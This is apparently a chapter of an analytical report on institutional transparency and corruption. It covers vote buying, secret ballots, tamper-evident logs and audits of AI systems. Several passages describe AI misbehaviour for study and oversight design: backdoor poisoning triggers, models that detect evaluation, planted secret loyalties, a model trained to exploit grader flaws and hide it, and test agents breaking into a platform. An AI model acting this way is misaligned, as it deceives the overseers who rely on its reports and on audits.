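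AI also makes false records easy to produce, which could make corruption harder to detect. When Indonesia's auditors reported a problem, it was usually bad paperwork. Half of the audited villages had not kept their daily spending ledger properly, 28 per cent lacked documents for materials they had received, and 17 per cent lacked receipts. Bad paperwork was a good clue to missing money, though not proof of theft. In villages that scored one standard deviation better on the auditors' administrative checklist, the share of spending that was missing was 5.5 percentage points lower. Any official can now ask an AI system for a complete and consistent set of ledgers, tender documents and delivery notes. Honest but disorganised villages will do this as well as thieves, so paperwork will lose most of its value as a clue while the theft continues.

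A case from Minas Gerais shows how this could defeat an audit. The town of Capelinha had presented fake receipts for 166,000 reais' worth of medical goods, and the auditors noticed that the stock records showed no such goods. Forging matching stock records would once have taken effort and some knowledge of how a storeroom works, but AI removes the need for both. AI can also generate plausible raw data to support falsified statistics.

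The logs that AI systems keep of their own decisions can also be forged, because whoever administers a log can usually alter it. A published log is therefore still the institution's own account of itself. Checking it requires evidence the institution does not control, such as a bank's record of the payment, a supplier's delivery data or a core sample from the road. Banks and suppliers will not want to publish all their data, but an overseer could check a single claim against it without releasing the rest. An AI reader with only a village's ledger can confirm that the figures add up, but with the quarry's sales records it can also find out whether the village bought the gravel.

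## When votes should stay secret

A secret vote is hardly worth buying, because the voter can take the money and still vote as they like. Secrecy also protects voters from threats, since an employer cannot punish a vote he cannot see. If outsiders can check votes, they can buy or coerce them, and this is the strongest argument against making everything public.

### The price of a visible vote

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) shows that a large group can cost far less to bribe than a single official. Its example has three neighbours who jointly own a green and a developer who wants to build on it, but the method works for larger groups too.

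Suppose 101 members of an organisation are voting on a measure that would cost each of them 10, so they all oppose it. It needs 51 yes votes to pass. A briber promises 11 to anyone whose yes vote is decisive, and 0.01 to any other yes voter. The table shows what one member gains or loses.

| Yes votes among the other 100 | Member votes no | Member votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| 49 or fewer (the measure fails either way) | 0 | +0.01 |
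| Exactly 50 (this member decides) | 0 | −10 + 11 = +1 |
| 51 or more (the measure passes either way) | −10 | −10 + 0.01 = −9.99 |

Voting yes pays better in every row, so all 101 members vote yes without having to guess what the others will do. The measure would have passed without any single member's vote, so no vote is decisive and nobody earns the 11. The briber pays 1.01 in total, and the members together lose 1,010. Bribing one official who stood to lose 10 would have cost more than 10.

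Even if the members foresee the scheme and promise one another to vote no, each still does better by breaking the promise. The briber can even leave out 49 of them. The other 52 yes votes are still one more than needed, the cost falls to 0.52, and the result looks like an honest, close vote.

The result depends on three assumptions: the briber can see individual votes, the voters believe the promise, and the voters do not organise.

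Getting members to believe the briber's promise is harder than the tiny payment suggests. If exactly 51 members voted yes, each of them would be decisive and the briber would owe 561 in total. Members have to trust that the briber could and would pay this, even though no court would enforce the agreement. Dal Bó thinks such trust is most plausible when the briber is a large company that deals with one legislature after another and wants a reputation for keeping its word.

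Voters can agree to fine anyone who votes yes, if they have some way to collect the fines. Dal Bó suggests that political parties partly serve this purpose. Members could also hold a secret vote beforehand on whether to require unanimity. Under unanimity every yes vote is decisive, so the briber would have to pay all 101 members, at a total cost of about 1,010. But if the switch to unanimity needs everyone's consent, the briber can block it by paying one member about 10. If any single member can require unanimity, every member has a veto and the organisation will struggle to decide anything.

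A secret ballot removes the first assumption. The briber can then promise money only for the result. To be confident of winning, the briber has to offer 51 members slightly more than 10 each, or about 510 in total. Secrecy therefore raises the cost of the bribe roughly five-hundredfold, although a briber who expects to gain more than 510 may still pay it.

### Chile's landlords

Employers have often controlled votes without elaborate contracts. Until 1958 each Chilean party printed its own ballot papers, so a voter had to ask for the Socialist paper to vote Socialist. According to *Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2006), large landowners taught their workers to sign their names, because only literate people could register, and then went with them to the polls. Many of these workers were *inquilinos*, who lived on the estate and were usually better off than the migrant labourers outside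 it. A landlord had little need to pay them for their votes because he could evict them.

In May 1958 a new law introduced a single official ballot paper that listed every party. Baland and Robinson compared the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965 in 246 municipalities. The right-wing parties, which the landowners supported, lost 16 percentage points in municipalities with fewer inquilinos than the median and 30 points in those with more. In the province of Colchagua their share fell from 70 per cent to under 23 per cent. Before the reform, municipalities with more inquilinos voted more heavily for the right, but by 1965 this difference had disappeared.

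Other changes may account for part of the difference. The Christian Democrats were winning over rural voters in the same years, and many more people had registered to vote by 1965. In the 1961 election, three years after the reform, the change was smaller and often not statistically significant, though Baland and Robinson had expected parties and voters to take time to adjust. Land prices support the evidence from the elections. In related work, Baland and Robinson estimate that political control made up 25 per cent of the value of Chilean land before 1958, so people who bought an estate were apparently paying for its votes as well as its land.

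Secrecy has to work in practice, and voters have to believe in it. France's ballots were supposedly secret long before 1913, but officials could often work out a vote from the thickness, colour or size of the paper. Ascencio and Chang (2024), in *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy?*, argue that politicians can weaken voters' trust in the secret ballot just by offering to buy votes. This would help explain why vote buying survives where ballots really are secret.

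### What happened when the Fed published its debates

An institution can publish its votes and still keep its debates private. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States, did this until 1993. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that no tapes or transcripts were kept after the minutes were published. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, most of them learned that an archive held nearly verbatim transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later the new ones, each five years after the meeting. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

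*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compared the four years before the change with the four years after. When members debated what to do about interest rates, they made 16 per cent fewer statements and asked 29 per cent fewer questions, but they spoke 30 per cent more words and cited 45 per cent more numbers. The meetings had become more scripted. The Fed also began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed short interjections and could explain part of the drop in statements and questions.

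To get around this problem, Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with those who had 20 more years of experience at the Fed. Newcomers have more of a reputation to build, so publication should affect them more. In the opening discussion of the economy, for which members prepare in advance, newcomers' use of numbers rose relative to veterans' by about half the earlier average. They also raised a wider range of topics. Both changes suggest that they were preparing more thoroughly. In the debate on interest rates, the number of questions they asked fell relative to veterans' by about half the earlier average, and they became somewhat less likely to disagree with Greenspan.

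In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) had already found that members voiced less dissent at the Fed after the change. But the effect was not statistically significant when Hansen and colleagues applied their comparison of newcomers and veterans to Meade and Stasavage's own measure of dissent.

Hansen and colleagues conclude that the better preparation mattered at least as much as the lost candour. After 1993, the topics that newcomers raised better predicted what their colleagues, and Greenspan in particular, discussed at the next meeting. Influence on the chair matters because the chair's preferred change in policy passes almost one for one into the final decision, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025). But Hansen and colleagues' measure of influence tracks the topics people discuss, so it does not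 show whether the committee set interest rates any better.

Some of the candid debate may have moved to private conversations. In *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, Swank, Swank and Visser (2006) argue that experts who want to look competent will hide their disagreements from the public. If they have to publish transcripts, they will debate beforehand, over lunch or in one another's offices, and then present a united front. Swank and colleagues find the Fed's record broadly consistent with this. They add that if only some members attend the informal meeting, the committee decides with less information than it would have if the formal meeting were secret.

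Hansen and colleagues doubt that such conversations explain their results. Rules discourage the whole committee from meeting informally, and the study's main results are mostly stronger for the presidents of the regional Fed banks alone, who do not share a building with the chair. This does not rule out private talks among the governors in Washington.

The gain in preparation may not carry over to committees today. In 1994, a statement full of figures was decent evidence that someone had studied them, but an AI system can now write one in seconds. Members presumably still fear being quoted.

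### Who can use the information?

A common reply to the argument for secrecy is that it applies to citizens but not to representatives. Citizens vote for themselves and owe nobody an explanation, while representatives vote on behalf of other people. Secret votes in parliament would protect members from bribers, but they would also prevent the electorate from seeing bad votes and punishing them.

Dal Bó's model helps show when this reply works. Suppose the 101 voters are legislators, and each loses an amount *s* if the public sees them vote yes. If votes are public, the briber has to compensate 52 legislators for this loss, which costs 52*s*, ignoring the pennies. If votes are secret and the electorate punishes nobody because it can't tell who is guilty, the price stays at about 510. Public voting therefore gives better protection when *s* is 20, because it raises the price to 1,040, but secrecy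 is much safer when *s* is 1, because public voting would lower the price to 52.

Dal Bó himself assumes that an electorate unable to see individual votes will throw out every member after a bad decision. On that assumption, public votes never cost more to buy than secret ones. Public voting instead lets the electorate remove corrupt members and keep honest ones, so the legislature improves over time. In both versions, public voting helps only if the people watching can recognise a bad vote and will act on it.

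This is a problem for the reply when donors lobby legislators. Information about politicians' records had little effect on voters in the six Metaketa trials, so *s* is probably close to zero for an obscure amendment, but the donor who wanted the amendment will check how every legislator voted. Dal Bó cites an estimate that certain American interest groups received benefits worth around 10,000 times what they spent on politics, and suggests that cheap offers like those in his model could partly explain this.

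Even so, secret votes in parliament seem a poor remedy. Donors might still learn from insiders how a member voted, while the electorate would not. A government can also make its offer to the district instead of the legislator, for example by promising a new bridge wherever the local member casts a decisive vote. Local people may then reward their member for a vote that harms the country as a whole.

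Jurors do not fit neatly into the distinction between people who vote for themselves and people who vote on behalf of others. They decide on behalf of the public, which suggests that their votes should be public. But jurors do not stand for re-election, so the public could do little with the information, while a defendant's friends could use it to pressure or punish them. Where a verdict has to be unanimous, it reveals every juror's final vote anyway, and secrecy mainly protects the discussion. Whether a vote should be secret therefore depends less on whom the voter acts for than on who could use knowledge of the vote, and for what.

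The question has arisen more recently in online groups called decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). A DAO uses programs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, to run its rules and treasury, and members vote on changes to them. Votes usually come with governance tokens, which people can buy and sell. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) explains that holders can often delegate their votes to somebody else. Delegates act as representatives, so the distinction between citizens and representatives implies that delegates should vote in public and ordinary holders in secret.

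In practice, both usually vote in public. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes interviews in which members admitted to following influential people to protect their own reputations. It also reports active marketplaces for votes, and proves within its model that the risk of systematic bribery rises as a DAO becomes more decentralised. This fits Dal Bó's result, since people who almost certainly won't decide the outcome have little reason to refuse a small payment. Researchers have also designed vote-buying schemes that outsiders could not detect, so the absence of visible bribery is weak evidence that none is happening.

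Public voting by delegates probably still makes sense, because holders can take back their votes from a delegate who misuses them. But losing those votes is a weaker penalty than a member of parliament losing their seat. A delegate may own enough tokens to influence decisions without anyone's support, or may use a pseudonym and return under another one. Secrecy for ordinary holders also wouldn't stop anyone from buying the tokens themselves.

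### Votes that nobody can prove

A secret ballot prevents other people from finding out how someone voted. Receipt-freeness is stricter and requires that voters cannot prove how they voted even if they want to. A printed slip that names the chosen candidate would help voters check the count, but it would also let them sell their votes. A polling booth protects voters fairly well as long as they leave without such a slip. Online voting has no booth, and the computer may keep a record that serves as a receipt.

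Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure (MACI), which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed in 2019, tries to solve this problem for votes on a public blockchain. It works roughly as follows:

1. Each voter registers a digital key for signing votes.
2. The voter signs a vote, encrypts it so that only a coordinator can read it, and posts it on the blockchain.
3. Until voting closes, the voter can send another encrypted message that replaces the key. Votes signed with the old key then stop counting, but nobody except the coordinator can tell.
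4. The coordinator decrypts the messages, discards the invalid votes, and publishes the result with a zero-knowledge proof. This is a mathematical proof that the count followed the rules, and it reveals nobody's vote.

A voter can still show a briber a signed yes vote, but this proves very little, because the vote is void if the voter had already replaced the key, and the briber cannot tell whether they had. MACI does not help someone who gives up control of their identity before registering, or who has a coercer beside them until voting closes.

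The coordinator cannot falsify the count, because the proof would fail, or drop a vote without being noticed, because the messages are on the blockchain. But the coordinator can refuse to publish a result and can read every vote. A briber who wins over the coordinator can therefore check who voted as agreed, while the public cannot see how anyone voted. For the members this is worse than open voting, where everybody has the same information. Several people could share the decryption key, so that a briber would have to corrupt more than one of them.

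AI assistants could bring back receipts that prove how someone voted. A member who is too busy to read 40 proposals may ask an AI agent to read them and vote. The agent's log would record the instruction and the vote. The member could show this log to a briber, or an employer could demand to see it. Auditors normally want logs that nobody can alter, but a voting log is safer if the member can freely rewrite it, because a vote buyer then can't rely on it as proof.

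## Opening an institution's AI systems to inspection

A ministry that uses AI to score bids for public contracts could call the system transparent after doing any one of five different things: publishing the rules the system is supposed to follow, disclosing how the developer trained it, letting outsiders test it, keeping records of who used it for what, or proving that the system the inspectors saw is the one scoring the bids. A minister who wants contracts to go to a friend's firm will offer whichever of these would not reveal the fraud.

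### Five meanings of "transparent AI"

The crudest way to favour a friend is through the scoring rules, for instance by giving extra points for an office in the friend's home town. Publishing the rules exposes this, and would also expose singular loyalty if the rules openly put a leader's orders above the law. But the system may not follow its published rules.

Disclosing the training data and process could reveal a bias that doesn't appear in the rules. If the developer trained the system on past tenders that the friend's firm had won corruptly, the system may learn to favour that firm, and an outsider with the data could notice. But a small amount of bad data is hard to find in a huge collection. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents could make a language model produce gibberish whenever a prompt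 contained a trigger phrase. The number needed hardly changed across models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A dishonest developer could also leave the planted documents out of the disclosure.

An inspector with access to the model can submit the same bid under two company names and compare the scores. This catches a consistent bias but misses one that depends on a trigger the inspector never tries, such as an odd phrase in the favoured company's bids. Testing may also be harder with more capable systems. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI and offers this only as a hypothesis, because it rests on one analyst's ratings of the six cases. American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Its workings are obscure mainly because they are a trade secret, and a court or legislature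 could order their disclosure. Some frontier models, by contrast, detect that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, so disclosure alone doesn't make tests of them reliable.

Records of how AI systems are used would expose a minister who has bids rescored until a friend wins. They are also the most direct evidence of exclusive access, because they show who has been using the strongest systems. They would not reveal a system's secret loyalty, because a system that already favours the friend needs no incriminating instruction.

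The last disclosure is proof that the ministry is running the system that inspectors tested, since it could show them an honest system and use a different one. An inspector can take a digital fingerprint of the file that holds the model, and a tamper-resistant chip in the ministry's computer can sign a statement giving the fingerprint of whatever the computer has loaded. If the fingerprints match and the chip is sound, the ministry is running the model that the inspector saw. The fingerprint also has to cover the standing instructions and the software around the model, because one added line preferring a certain company number could decide every tender without changing the model. This proof exposes a swap, but it can't reveal a hidden loyalty that the inspector missed.

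### How a log can reveal tampering

Records of how an institution uses its AI systems do little to prevent corruption if the people they incriminate can secretly rewrite them. An append-only log, which lets people add entries but not change old ones, uses a hash function to make rewriting detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short string, called its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find two texts that share a hash.

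Suppose the ministry's log has four entries. Firm A's bid scored 71, firm B's scored 64 and firm C's scored 88, and the ministry gave the contract to firm A. The log works as follows:

1. Software computes the hash of each entry.
2. It joins the hashes of entries 1 and 2 and hashes the result, then does the same for entries 3 and 4.
3. It joins these two new hashes and hashes them again. The final hash is called the root.
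4. The ministry publishes the root, and outsiders keep copies.

This structure is a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. Suppose an official wants to hide that the best bid lost, and changes firm C's score from 88 to 58. The table uses invented two-character hashes, though real ones are much longer.

| Item | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 1: firm A scored 71 | 4c | 4c |
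| Entry 2: firm B scored 64 | e1 | e1 |
| Entry 3: firm C scored 88, later 58 | 92 | 0b |
| Entry 4: contract to firm A | 7d | 7d |
| Entries 1 and 2 together | a8 | a8 |
| Entries 3 and 4 together | 35 | f6 |
| Root | c9 | 1e |

Anyone who kept the original root, c9, can see that it no longer matches. Firm C can also check its own entry without reading the others. It hashes the entry to get 92, joins this with 7d to get 35, and joins a8 with 35 to get c9. It needs only two hashes from the ministry, 7d and a8, and would need 20 in a log of a million entries.

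The log can grow without losing this protection. If the ministry adds entries 5 to 8, the new root is the hash of c9 joined with a hash that covers the four new entries. Anyone who has the old root therefore needs only one more hash to confirm that the first four entries are unchanged.

This works only if outsiders hold the root. If only the ministry has it, the official can change the entry, recompute everything and present 1e as the original root. The ministry could also show one root to the auditors and another to the bidders, so outsiders have to compare their copies. Web browsers have used public logs like this since the 2010s to help catch wrongly issued security certificates.

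A log cannot show that an entry was true when somebody wrote it. If the official falsely enters 58 for firm C on the first day, the log will preserve that number, just as a tamper-proof ledger in an Indonesian village would have preserved the bill for missing gravel. A log also cannot reveal an event that nobody entered, though a bidder who gets a receipt immediately can notice if its bid later goes missing.

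AI has an advantage over clerks here, because an inspector can rerun an AI system's decision but not a clerk's past judgement. An inspector who has the logged bid and the fingerprinted model can run the bid again and see whether it scores 58 or 88, provided the ministry also recorded any random choices the system made.

### Checking secrets without publishing them

Much of the evidence about an institution, such as bidders' prices or patients' records, is confidential for good reasons. Structured transparency lets an overseer check a specific claim against confidential data without seeing or releasing the rest. Forethought, the research group behind the report on AI-enabled coups, has sketched how AI could make such checks for democratic oversight.

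In the simpler version, an oversight body requests comprehensive records from an institution, and AI systems compare them with what the institution has told the public and flag each discrepancy with its type and severity. People investigate the serious ones but never read most of the data. In the more ambitious version, the institution continuously deposits records in a secure computing environment where no human can see the full set, and the AI systems flag discrepancies as the records arrive. The public could receive summaries straight away.

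Forethought gives the example of the British Post Office, which prosecuted hundreds of branch managers over shortfalls in accounts kept by its Horizon software. The Post Office insisted that Horizon was reliable, while people at the Post Office and the software's supplier knew of faults. A reviewer with access to the fault reports could have compared them with the public statements years before the courts did. Such a review would not have helped if the Post Office had left those reports out of the records it deposited for review.

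Forethought thinks today's AI systems could do the basic comparison decently. They may, however, raise too many false alarms when checking very large amounts of data. Continuous access would probably also require new laws, which the institutions under review might resist, so Forethought suggests starting with oversight bodies that already have the data.

An institution that chooses its own reviewer can pick a lenient model or write instructions that set the threshold for a "serious" discrepancy too high. In Albania, the agency that built Diella is under investigation for rigging tenders, so a reviewer of its choosing would have reassured nobody. An independent audit office is a better choice, though a government may control that too. Rival parties could each appoint a reviewer to examine the same records, and human auditors could investigate any disagreement. The reviewer should also report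 regularly on how many records it has checked, because otherwise a lack of reported problems could mean either that the institution is clean or that somebody has switched the reviewer off.

An independently chosen AI reviewer may still not be independent, because it may run on the same model as another reviewer or the system under review. Suppose a reviewer misses 10 per cent of false claims. Adding a second reviewer whose errors are unrelated to the first's would cut this to 1 per cent, but adding a second copy of the same model would leave it near 10. The worst case is a reviewer built on the same model as the system it reviews. If that model has a secret loyalty, the reviewer may find nine in ten ordinary errors and still pass over every discrepancy that benefits the party it is loyal to. It would then score well on a test that used only planted ordinary errors. Using models from different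 companies helps, but only a handful of companies make the strongest models, and their methods and data overlap. It therefore seems wise for people to check a random sample of the records that the AI reviewers have passed.

### What governments and companies disclose

Most governments have started modestly, with a public register that briefly describes each system. The British government announced in February 2024 that central departments had to publish records of their important algorithmic tools. By January 2025 the register had 33 records, according to the Public Accounts Committee of the House of Commons. The Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 public bodies in 2024 which AI systems they were using or trying out. They named 433, of which only 5 per cent were in the national algorithm register. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office found in December 2023 that 20 of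 23 agencies had listed about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI, but only five of the 20 had given complete information.

All three registers have grown since then. Most omissions were probably due to neglect, since describing software is tedious and an official who leaves it out faces little penalty. But neglect makes it easier to hide a system deliberately, because one more omission attracts no attention. An audit office found the Dutch gap only by asking public bodies directly. Registers also tend to leave out military and intelligence systems, which matter most for a seizure of power.

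AI companies vary widely in how much they disclose about their models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores developers' disclosure out of 100. The average was 41 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024, though the researchers had made the criteria more demanding. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies were especially secretive about training data and how people use their models. Only IBM described its training data in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce it. The index measures how much companies disclose, not whether they are honest, so a company could earn a high score with false documents.

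Some disclosure is now mandatory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to release a report with each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They may redact trade secrets but must describe and justify what they removed and keep the unredacted version for five years. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

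Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and to give the EU's AI Office fuller documentation on request. Since August 2026, the office has also been able to demand access to a model to evaluate it, and to fine developers. These powers make the act the strongest of the three regimes on paper, because the office can test a model instead of relying on the developer's description. However, the act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. None of the three laws gives the public access to records of who used a model for what, or proof that a tested model is the one in use.

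### Inspectors inside the laboratories

Outsiders used to test AI models mostly just before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that this is too late. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo traces the problem to a much earlier stage of development. Tests of the finished model also cannot reveal the many risks that depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model.

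An outsider who sees confidential evidence can reach a different judgement from the public. In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic judged that there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the internal version for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the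 public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to veto or redact this review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that they changed no conclusions during the company's check before publication. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing such an unflattering assessment to be published. But the review relied solely on Anthropic's report, so it tested the company's reasoning more than the underlying facts.

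METR had much better access to the facts in its next project but could publish less of the evidence. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They concluded that progress was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

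McCandlish's second reason deserves some weight, since publishing a recipe for faster AI development could increase the danger that METR was studying. But readers can't tell which redactions are meant to prevent that and which protect the company. Cotra (2026) raises a broader problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Auditors usually check clear claims against settled standards, but the study of whether people could lose control of AI has neither. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, concludes that the evidence should be public so that other researchers can work out what the standards should be. Readers also need the evidence to assess an expert's verdict when it is largely a judgement call.

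In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over whole reports.

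On 15 October, Anthropic announced better terms for METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need Anthropic's approval to publish. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out some of the terms, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds details about Apollo's access.

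| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks, whose members OpenAI must approve |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment staff, but without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Agreed models, periods and questions, and employees whom OpenAI selects | A few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and selected tests |
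| Company's power over the report | No veto over findings, but can require narrow redactions | Can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions, and bars results about internal-only models |
| Evaluator's recourse | Can publicly question a redaction | Can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Can publish which access requests OpenAI refused, and gives a board committee the full findings |

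The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious gap. If an executive wanted exclusive access to a powerful system, or used one to plant a secret loyalty in its successor, that system would probably be internal. Transluce could report its findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and this is a safeguard as long as the committee is independent of the executive.

Apollo's terms also limit how it can use tips from employees. According to passages from Apollo quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but corruption often comes to light because one person talks. OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo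 may interview.

thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged on 12 September. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made similar criticisms. They know the company well, though they also have a grievance against it.

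Even under generous terms, the company keeps a good deal of influence because it chooses its evaluators and can decline to invite them back. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face break-in from OpenAI's offices. According to The Indian Express, they stood by their findings but acknowledged that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Such pressure could begin to compromise evaluators' independence even if no one acts in bad faith.

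Personal ties add to the pressure. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one co-author of METR's November assessment received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR has since required anyone in that position to withdraw. METR takes no money from AI companies, but has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work at them. Anthropic likens embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but a bank cannot choose its examiner. Brazil's audit lottery was stronger in this respect because the mayors had no say in it.

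### Can auditors find a secret loyalty?

Auditors can sometimes find an AI model's hidden aim if they have deep access to the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams that had its parameters and training data found the aim. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it failed. This small experiment suggests that outsiders who can only chat with a model, as most of the public can, would struggle to find a secret loyalty.

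*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri and colleagues, tested automated auditing on 56 models with planted behaviours, including secret loyalties to a country. The models did not admit to these behaviours when asked. An AI investigator uncovered many of them, but its success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Those with extra training against confessing were harder to audit.

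Real cases would probably be even harder, because in these experiments the auditors knew there was something to find and the people who planted it wanted a fair test. A corrupt executive would want the audit to fail, could test the model against the usual auditing methods beforehand, and might make the loyalty appear only in rare circumstances. Audits can find crude loyalties and make planting one riskier, but a clean audit is weak evidence that a model has none.

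Evaluators have also concentrated on a different danger, models that acquire bad aims by accident. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does claim that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, the category closest to secret loyalties, is low. Going by its table of contents, that claim gets less than a page, while the wider discussion of misalignment runs to more than 60.

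Catching the people who plant a loyalty in a model may be easier than finding the loyalty once the model is finished. They need training data, computing time and usually some colleagues, so a complete log of training runs, with outsiders holding the root, would make their work much harder to hide. Apollo's pilot comes fairly close to this, because it covers training data and intermediate versions of models. But Apollo will examine whether training gives models a reason to subvert their controls, not whether somebody at the company planted a loyalty.

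## Dividing power among many holders

A secret loyalty that an audit misses does less damage if the disloyal AI system controls only part of an institution. Decentralisation divides power among holders who cannot command one another, so anyone trying to capture the institution has to win over several of them, and those who stay honest can object.

### Four ways to divide power

Devolution hands decisions to lower governments, for example by letting a town council choose who builds the town's roads. Separation of powers splits one job among different bodies, so that, for instance, one writes the procurement rules, another awards the contracts and a court hears complaints. Competition between providers lets users choose among several bodies that do the same job. Technical distribution spreads data and computing across many machines, so the system keeps running if some fail.

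A system can be distributed in one of these senses and centralised in another. Suppose 50 regional governments each run their own procurement office, but all rent the same bid-scoring program from one company, which runs it on thousands of computers in ten cities. Procurement is legally devolved and the computing is distributed, but anyone who can alter the company's next update can decide who wins contracts in all 50 regions. Conversely, a treasury might keep its payment system on one computer but divide control by requiring four officials from rival parties to sign every payment. Spreading a system across machines protects it from fires and power cuts, but it protects against corruption only if different people control the machines.

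Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose applying separation of powers and federalism to AI. They treat certain advanced systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, and want each to check the others. They use "actor" to describe how much influence the systems have, without implying that AI is a person. This helps in asking who gains power when an institution adopts AI. But a developer can retrain its own model, so the model may not be an independent check on the developer.

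### How many holders does a captor need?

Under a threshold rule, an action needs the consent of at least *k* out of *n* holders. Suppose four of seven officials have to approve any large payment from a public fund, and a captor has a 10 per cent chance of winning over each official, independently of the others. The chance of controlling exactly *i* of them is C(7, *i*) × 0.1^*i* × 0.9^(7 − *i*), where C(7, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* officials from seven. The chances for four, five, six and seven officials add up to about 0.27 per cent. If one official could approve the payment alone, the chance would be 10 per cent, so the rule makes theft nearly 37 times less likely.

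Now suppose all seven rely on an AI adviser from the same supplier, and there is a 5 per cent chance that a captor controls the supplier and, through its advice, every vote. The total risk is 5 per cent plus 0.27 per cent of the remaining 95 per cent, or about 5.3 per cent. Requiring all seven to agree, or adding more officials who use the same adviser, would still leave a risk of at least 5 per cent.

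A captor may also want to paralyse the fund. If four of the seven officials refuse every payment, only three can vote yes and nothing passes. In general, blocking takes *n* − *k* + 1 holders. The table shows both risks for the case without the shared supplier.

| Approvals needed out of seven | Chance that a captor can force a payment | Chance that a captor can block every payment |
|---|---|---|
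| 3 | 2.6% | 0.02% |
| 4 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 0.0006% | 15% |
| 7 | 0.00001% | 52% |

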